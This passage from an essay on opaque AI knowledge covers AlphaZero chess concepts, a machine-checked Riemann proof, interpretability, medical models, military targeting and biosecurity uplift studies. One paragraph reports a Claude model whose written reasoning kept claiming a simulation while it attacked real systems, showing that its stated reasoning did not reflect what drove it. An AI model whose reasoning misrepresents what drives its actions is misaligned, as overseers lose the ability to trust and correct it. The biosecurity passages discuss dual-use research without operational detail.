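at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers on the better and worse lines. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The team then tested each candidate by using example positions to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept, and checking whether it played better in new positions of the same type. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest as insufficiently new, because patterns from grandmasters' games could reproduce them too well, which left fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

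Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three of the four grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each round, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterward. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

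One puzzle gives an example of what they were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakens the black king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses.

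The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson. The players may have just learned to look for odd moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although world champions already do that. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That seems fair for the concepts that the grandmasters learned. But the team had selected concepts that could be taught to another program, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

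### Proved but not yet understood

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

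On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The people who develop Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the library states the hypothesis correctly, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs also accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof, provided that set theory is sound.

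None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report predicting that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The argument does at least build on human work. In the same report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

The proof soon became far shorter. Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on both versions, and both passed. Because the shortest proof is rarely the easiest to follow, Sernau's team also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one.

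Even so, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that day that a complete human explanation was still missing. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. This is progress towards understanding, since a mathematician can now see roughly how the pieces fit together and which ones to study.

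AI could presumably write the explanation too, but the computer's check would not cover that explanation. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A reader could therefore study an explanation carefully and learn an argument that no computer had checked.

Mathematicians had begun to argue about this before the Riemann proof appeared. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good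 measure of insight because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study and simplify those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories argue that if companies produce answers faster than people can absorb them, answers will accumulate without people fully understanding the ideas behind them.

More than 7,000 people had added their names within a week, but not everyone was persuaded. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that understanding gives mathematics its value, but argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups spans thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral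 researcher in Munich, also agrees about understanding, but complains that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so it is strange to blame machines for being good at producing results.

Nguyen is right that no single person understands all of mathematics. But somebody understood each part of the classification of the finite simple groups when they wrote it, and a newcomer could ask them about it. The Riemann proof may contain long stretches that no person has ever understood. This matters less for safety than for mathematics, because the theorem is true either way. For now, people lose the ability to see what else the method can do.

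### Right answers without reasons

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard account of opacity in a 2009 article about computer simulations. For Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether to trust its result. A process can become less opaque as the person learns more about it, unless it is *essentially* opaque, which means that the kind of creature they are prevents them from ever knowing everything relevant.

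At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 16 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof as it stood on 20 November. The compact version, which existed by 25 November, would take less than four weeks. Someone could read every line without understanding the proof, but the shorter version made reading it tedious but feasible for one person.

AI models would be hard to understand even if their calculations were shorter. A weather simulation has far too many steps for anyone to follow, but each step applies a rule that a physicist wrote down. Training sets the billions of numbers in an AI model, and nobody knows what most of them do. An engineer can inspect any of these numbers and repeat the arithmetic by hand without learning why the answer is right.

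In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model that could tell whether a photograph of the back of the eye came from a man or a woman. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs differed by sex. The team mapped the areas that most influenced the model, such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, but the maps did not show what about those areas differed between men and women. In the years since, researchers have found some differences in the vessels, so people are beginning to understand this case too.

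What a model writes when asked for its reasons may not match what drives its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes an investigation by Anthropic into security exercises that went wrong. The company had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real computer systems. One model kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks did not reliably stop. Anthropic concluded that the model's written reasoning alone was not enough to infer what it believed.

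A model's opacity does not by itself harm anyone. For example, no patient is worse off merely because nobody knows how a model sorts photographs of eyes. People are opaque too, since almost everyone can recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how they do it.

### Distinctions without a human concept

In all the cases so far, people lacked an idea, an overview or a reason that they could probably acquire. Pierucci and colleagues consider whether an AI model might use a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, so that even a researcher with full access to the model could not say what the distinction was. They call this a "xeno-representation", from the Greek word for foreign. Their example is a point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model may store both as positions in the same space of numbers, so a halfway point exists, but people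 have no word for it and no obvious way to form one. A mermaid would not count as a xeno-representation, because anyone who knows about women and fish can understand the combination.

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. At any moment, a model is in some internal state. A property of the model, such as "it is thinking of Paris", divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't, so every set of states counts as a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one can number all finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the shortest.

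If there are infinitely many possible states, some properties of those states have no finite description. Georg Cantor's method from 1891 shows why. The properties that anyone could describe form a numbered list, and each can be paired with a different state. A new property can then be defined, which state 1 has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, state 2 has exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so no finite description picks it out.

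Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. Each property has a finite description, which is a list of yes or no for every state, but hardly any has a short one. Fewer than one in a million has a description even 20 binary digits shorter than the full list.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about AI. The same argument applies to a thermometer whose temperature can take any value in a range, and nobody thinks that thermometers have concepts beyond our own. Nearly all the properties in the count are arbitrary sets that no machine uses. A more serious problem is that a trained model is a finite file, so one can describe any distinction it computes by pointing to the part of the file that computes it. A model therefore cannot use any of the indescribable properties. The count does not show whether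 people could understand the descriptions of the properties it does use, which is the question that matters.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that the presence of xeno-representations in real models is an open empirical question, and they suggest how to look for them. Most researchers start with a human concept, such as deception, and search for it inside the model. The proposal is to start from the model instead. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs reliably across many inputs, and then change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In symbols, they would check whether

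P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where Z is the pattern, Y is some measurable behaviour, and "do" means that the researcher sets the pattern by hand. They would make random changes of the same size for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will alter what a model does. They would also test the effect on fresh data, to avoid being fooled by one coincidence among thousands of candidates. If the pattern passes and every attempt to name it gives a weak or unstable answer, it is a candidate.

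The tests for recurrence and influence are sound, and researchers already use similar ones. The last step is weaker, because failing to name a pattern is poor evidence that it cannot be named. The pattern might be a mix of several familiar concepts, or the researchers might not have tried hard enough. One concept in the chess study would have looked like a promising candidate because Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what its example positions had in common, yet the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

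Pierucci and colleagues describe hypothetical xeno-representations and report no search of their own. They cite experiments in which AI agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked nearly perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when the training rewarded only success at the task. These results show that machines can communicate in ways people struggle to read. But a code that is hard to read may still express ordinary thoughts, as wartime ciphers did.

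There is also some evidence on the other side. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although the program never saw a human game and wasn't rewarded for thinking like a person. Apparently, very different kinds of players can arrive at some of the same ideas because of the game itself. Pierucci and colleagues would reply that researchers mostly find human concepts because they mostly look for them. This is a reasonable criticism of the method, and it makes the absence of known xeno-representations weaker evidence that none exist, but it isn't evidence that they do.

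### Is anything beyond human understanding?

Philosophers disagreed about the limits of the human mind long before there were AI models. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that it has none that matter. He describes people as "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in this sense and that understanding is a form of computation. On this view, people could understand anything that another mind can, given enough time and memory, and they can add to both with notebooks and computers.

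The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some truths may be beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn points out that a monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and that no monkey will ever grasp what an electron is. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn sees no reason to expect that evolution equipped them to understand every truth. His main example is consciousness. We learn about the brain through the senses and about experience through introspection, and McGinn argues that neither can reveal what connects the two. The connection would not be magical, and a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

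If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand anything that machines discover, even if machines discover it first. The Riemann proof would be a very long explanation that people have not finished learning, and a xeno-representation would be a concept that they have not learned yet. If McGinn is right, a machine with a different way of forming concepts might discover truths that people could test and use but never understand. Even then, today's models may not have discovered such truths, because they learn largely from what people have written and may share many of our blind spots.

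Both arguments have weak points. Deutsch infers that anyone who can run a program can understand what it does, a step the philosopher John Searle had already questioned in 1980. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Someone who worked through an alien mind's reasoning with pencil and paper might likewise fail to understand it. Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's argument on the grounds that the monkey cannot understand even the question about electrons, whereas people can at least ask about consciousness. McGinn also has trouble giving a clear example of a truth that people cannot grasp, since nobody can state one.

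AI could eventually supply better evidence than McGinn or Deutsch had. Suppose researchers found a pattern in a model that passed every test for recurrence and influence, but people still could not understand it after decades of lessons from machines that could use it. That would not prove McGinn right, but it would be hard for Deutsch to explain. So far, the evidence slightly favours Deutsch. The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero in a few sessions, and mathematicians had a partial guide to the Riemann proof within two days.

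Deutsch's conclusion is about what people can understand given enough time, but they may not have enough. Wiener worried that the operator might understand the machine only after its task was over, which could happen even if people are able to understand every truth. Mathematicians can study a proof for years, but a doctor with a sick patient may have to decide the same day whether to trust a prediction that nobody can explain.

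## What happens when people act on machine results they cannot explain?

Usually nothing bad happens. People take medicines and board aircraft without knowing how they work, and mostly come to no harm. Harm becomes likely when conditions change after an organisation has adopted a system that did well in tests, and other people and systems have come to depend on it. The system starts to make mistakes, and nobody can tell why, or even which of its answers are wrong.

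Suppose a hospital buys a program that reliably finds lung tumours, but no doctor can explain how. After a few good years, the hospital employs fewer radiologists, and its scheduling software books operations directly from the program's output. Then the hospital replaces its scanners. The new images look the same to a person, but their contrast is slightly different. Because the program relied on contrast, it begins to miss one type of tumour. If the doctors had known about this reliance, they could have predicted the problem when they ordered the scanners. Instead, they learn of the missed tumours when patients come back with advanced cancers, and they may never connect the cancers with the scanners.

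### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls the gap between what works and what people understand "intellectual debt". People benefit from a result now and explain it later, if at all. Aspirin dates from 1897, and Zittrain puts the explanation of how it works at 1995, but patients benefited from it in the meantime. He doesn't object to using unexplained results as such, but he worries that AI lets people do so in almost every field at once, while nobody keeps a record of what is still unexplained.

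People who don't know why a system works can't predict how it will handle an unusual case. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology painted a plastic turtle that still looked like a turtle to people, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. Nobody could have predicted this from the classifier's excellent record on ordinary photographs.

Systems can also interfere with one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the cheapest copy of an ordinary book about fly genetics cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. Two sellers had apparently set their prices by formula. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and at that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Each rule was easy to understand and would have been harmless alone.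 Zittrain expects stranger results when thousands of AI models that nobody can understand start to use one another's output.

Zittrain proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where people use unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones most need explaining. This record wouldn't have saved the hospital's patients by itself, but whoever ordered new scanners would at least have known to ask whether they would affect any of those answers.

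### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a group of researchers decided not to rely on machine results they could not explain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that they wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which learn through layers of simple connected units and are hard to interpret. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, a network ranked the first as riskier 86% of the time on one set of records. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score, did so 77% of the time.

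The group also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Any doctor would find this odd, but the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that was keeping them alive.

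Ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 asthmatics die with intensive care and 20 would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk is right on the old records and on any new records from the same hospitals, because all of those patients got intensive care. The other 15 deaths happen only if a hospital acts on the prediction and withholds that care.

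The neural networks had learned from the same kind of records, so the researchers assumed they had picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks could have learned that pregnancy protects people from pneumonia.

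Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that was both readable and accurate. For each patient it calculates

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of features.

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the pairs cover combinations such as age and cancer. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least a point, which raises an otherwise average risk of death from about 11% to about 25%.

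The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, a popular opaque method. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see that and set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. The curves also showed two suspicious patterns that the earlier study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment.

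This is good evidence that people don't always have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data are a table with 46 columns. The evidence is weaker for larger models. When Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms, and they examined only the most important ones for three patients. People can also read a pattern without knowing what causes it. The researchers understood the asthma rule because somebody knew about intensive care, but they could only guess why the risk curve jumps at age 86.

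### Doctors who get used to the machine

The pneumonia networks harmed nobody because the researchers did not use them on patients. Hospitals now use opaque AI routinely, and researchers have measured some of what happens when doctors come to depend on it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI model that draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma, without giving a reason. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such models and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after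 (145 of 648). If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about 60 of every thousand patients they examined without it, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

The AI may not have caused the whole drop. The study was not a randomised trial, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The centres also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been rushed. But people who get used to the boxes could plausibly look less carefully without them. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is on. A clinic that uses the AI could therefore be better off on most days but less able to cope when it fails.

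### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Some reports have blamed AI for the strike, but the public evidence doesn't yet show how much AI had to do with it.

The system is Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It combines satellite images and other intelligence to help military staff find and select targets. Maven is not a weapon that chooses its own targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was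 used...* (June 2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in the review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI, and Erfan's newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's report, identifies the AI as Palantir's Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

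The Pentagon has not published its findings. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which draws on CNN's reporting. Newsweek had found no published results as of late November. Until the findings appear, outsiders can't check whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed on an old entry that people had made, or how long anyone reviewed the target before approving the strike.

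Most of the reported causes have little to do with opacity. Old images, for example, would mislead even a system that everyone fully understood. Planners working without AI made a similar mistake in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its previous address.

Haste is a separate problem, because a better explanation would not have helped an officer who had no time to read it. Many teams work at once and can prepare targets in advance, but a pace of a thousand targets a day still discourages people from asking when a satellite took a picture.

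Opacity would be to blame if Maven had ranked the school highly for reasons its users could not see, or had given them no way to tell how old the images were. Either is possible, but no published evidence shows it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The danger does seem familiar, based on what is public so far. If the reports are correct, people trusted a machine's output without checking it, which they can do with any machine.

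### Trials in place of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London thinks critics of opaque AI in medicine are asking for explanations that medicine has rarely had for its own treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies people's moods. They can rely on randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, so a large difference in results between the groups almost certainly comes from the treatment.

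London argues that doctors have sometimes done more harm by trusting explanations than by doing without them. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model will miss illnesses that a more accurate one would catch.

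London also has a good answer to the pneumonia case. The prediction about asthmatics was correct, given the care they normally receive. But it would have been a mistake to use that prediction to decide who gets the care, because hospitals could not work that out from the records. London would let hospitals use an opaque model only for specific tasks on which it has tested well against the alternatives, and would have them keep checking it afterwards.

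This is mostly convincing, but it omits that the researchers learned from reading a rule that the records couldn't settle the question. They could also have learned this from a trial of the neural network, but only after enough asthmatics had died at home. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

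A trial can replace an explanation if it tests the decision people will make, on the kind of people that decision will affect, and if the harm from any failures is tolerable. Drug trials usually meet these conditions. An aspirin tablet stays the same from year to year, and the human body changes little. But a company may update an AI model every few months, while the equipment and patients around it also change, so an old trial may describe a system that no longer exists. Testing is harder still when a hospital uses several opaque models, because they might interfere with each other. Ten models form 45 possible pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

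Trials are also bad at ruling out rare disasters. If a system runs n times without failing, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. The runs must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Nobody could test Wiener's missile computer this way, because every realistic run would be a nuclear crisis.

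Other dangerous industries combine such estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found this in all five sectors they studied, including nuclear power and aviation. Engineers can give a guarantee about a machine more easily when they have designed each part and know what it does, but AI developers don't design their models this way. Touzet and colleagues add that watching a model in the laboratory is unlikely to show for certain what it will do elsewhere. They want more research into AI that people can prove safe.

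### Checking without understanding

AI has begun to supply firm guarantees about ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

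The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. This finds many bugs but can't show that none remain. Even a 100-byte file can have more than 10^240 different contents, and an attacker may need just one version that the tests missed, whereas a proof can cover every possible version.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) are more than ten times as long as the first version of the Riemann proof, and one person would need about 170 years to read them. As with the Riemann proof, nobody has to read them. As the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and force the model to try again.

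The guarantee is narrow, however. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the test programs will finish without a crash or a memory error, but they may still give a wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

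Trying to prove that the pneumonia network is safe would run into the same difficulty. One could perhaps prove that the network never rates a patient with asthma at lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without it, but someone would first have to think of asthma. The researchers in the 1990s learned about the asthma problem from a rule they could read, and no one noticed the similar problem with chest pain until Caruana and colleagues looked at the curve.

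## Could AI discoveries help a few people kill many?

The pneumonia networks were dangerous because they might have contained errors that nobody could see, but knowledge can also be dangerous when it is correct and well understood. Joy feared this when he wrote that knowledge alone might one day be enough for mass destruction. AI could bring that day closer by designing a new weapon, or by teaching untrained people to make one that experts already know how to make. There is still little evidence that AI can design new weapons. There is more evidence about teaching, because researchers have tested it with real people, and AI helped the participants much less than its test scores suggested.

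*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's definitions of several kinds. A data hazard is a specific piece of information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to dangerous information that is already public. A scientist who publicly warns of a danger but keeps the details secret avoids the data hazard but may still create the other two.

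### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People keep drawing, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but physicists could not have been sure of that before they did the research. Bostrom doubts that cities would have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials.

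The argument has four premises. First, people will go on making discoveries. Second, at least one possible discovery would let a small group devastate civilisation. Third, some people would use it. Fourth, governments as they are now could not reliably stop them. Bostrom defines devastating civilisation as something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving the world's economic output for more than a decade.

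The third premise may be true even though hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people, because the risk depends on how many people could do it as well as on the fraction who would. Suppose each person with the ability has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out such an attack. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 1%. If a million people have it, an attack in that time is nearly certain. Training doesn't guarantee good character either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory had sent the poisoned letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

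The second premise is the weakest, because nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball. Every weapon that has killed on a vast scale has needed the resources of a state. The urn also makes discoveries look more separate than they are. Research that teaches people how a virus spreads also helps them make vaccines, so a dangerous discovery may come with a defence against it. Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to assume there is no black ball, which seems right. But that is a weak basis for the measures he considers, which include surveillance of nearly everyone. As Bostrom recognises, a government with that much power could itself cause humanity to permanently lose control over its future.

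So it matters a great deal whether AI is actually making mass killing easier, and for whom.

### New designs

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an exercise they had done for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Their AI model normally proposed molecules that might make good medicines. When they had it look for poisons instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

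The company made none of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked or how many a chemist could have made. Designing a poison is also easier than designing a medicine, which has to help the patient without doing much harm elsewhere in the body. The exercise showed that a machine can produce a large data hazard in an afternoon, and that its builders may not have thought about this beforehand, as Urbina and colleagues said they hadn't. But a new poison adds little to what an attacker can already do, because existing ones are deadly enough. The hard parts are making the poison and spreading it, and a poison doesn't copy itself.

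In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute in California made the first working viruses whose entire genomes an AI model had designed. These were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The scientists used a virus isolated from the sewers of Paris in 1935 as their template (Igiogbe, 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*). The model had learned from trillions of letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The scientists tested about 300 of its designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

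A success rate of about 5% is high enough to be useful to anyone who can test a few hundred designs, but that testing takes a good laboratory and the skill to use it. The template was also one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, with only 11 genes, and the scientists had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the model's training data. Nobody has shown that a model could design a new virus that spreads among people. Such a virus would also be harder to test, because there is no check for how it would spread through a city that is as easy as seeing whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish.

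Even so, the science is moving quickly. Wong and Tee (2026) write in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that the science has crossed an important line. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that it is outpacing regulation.

### Test scores

Researchers call the help that AI gives a person "uplift". They measure it against the other help the person could have had, usually the internet. If an AI model repeats what a quick web search would have found, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks.

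AI models do very well on written tests of biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biology and programming together, finds that leading models match or beat human experts. In one real experiment, a small OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA.

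AI can give novices some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 people who were new to biology. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had some scientific or technical training. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this result with the much weaker evidence from laboratories.

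Planning a whole experiment is harder than answering questions about one. When *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on complete plans for a common type of DNA experiment, the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each, it failed 14 of the 50 tasks that asked for a full written procedure. It made small mistakes that an experienced biologist would have caught, but rarely lacked basic knowledge. One such mistake can ruin a plan. If a plan has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 35% of the time.

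Tests also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas many tests use charts and pictures chosen for scientific papers.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human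 guidance, using harmless materials, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both rates were lower than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

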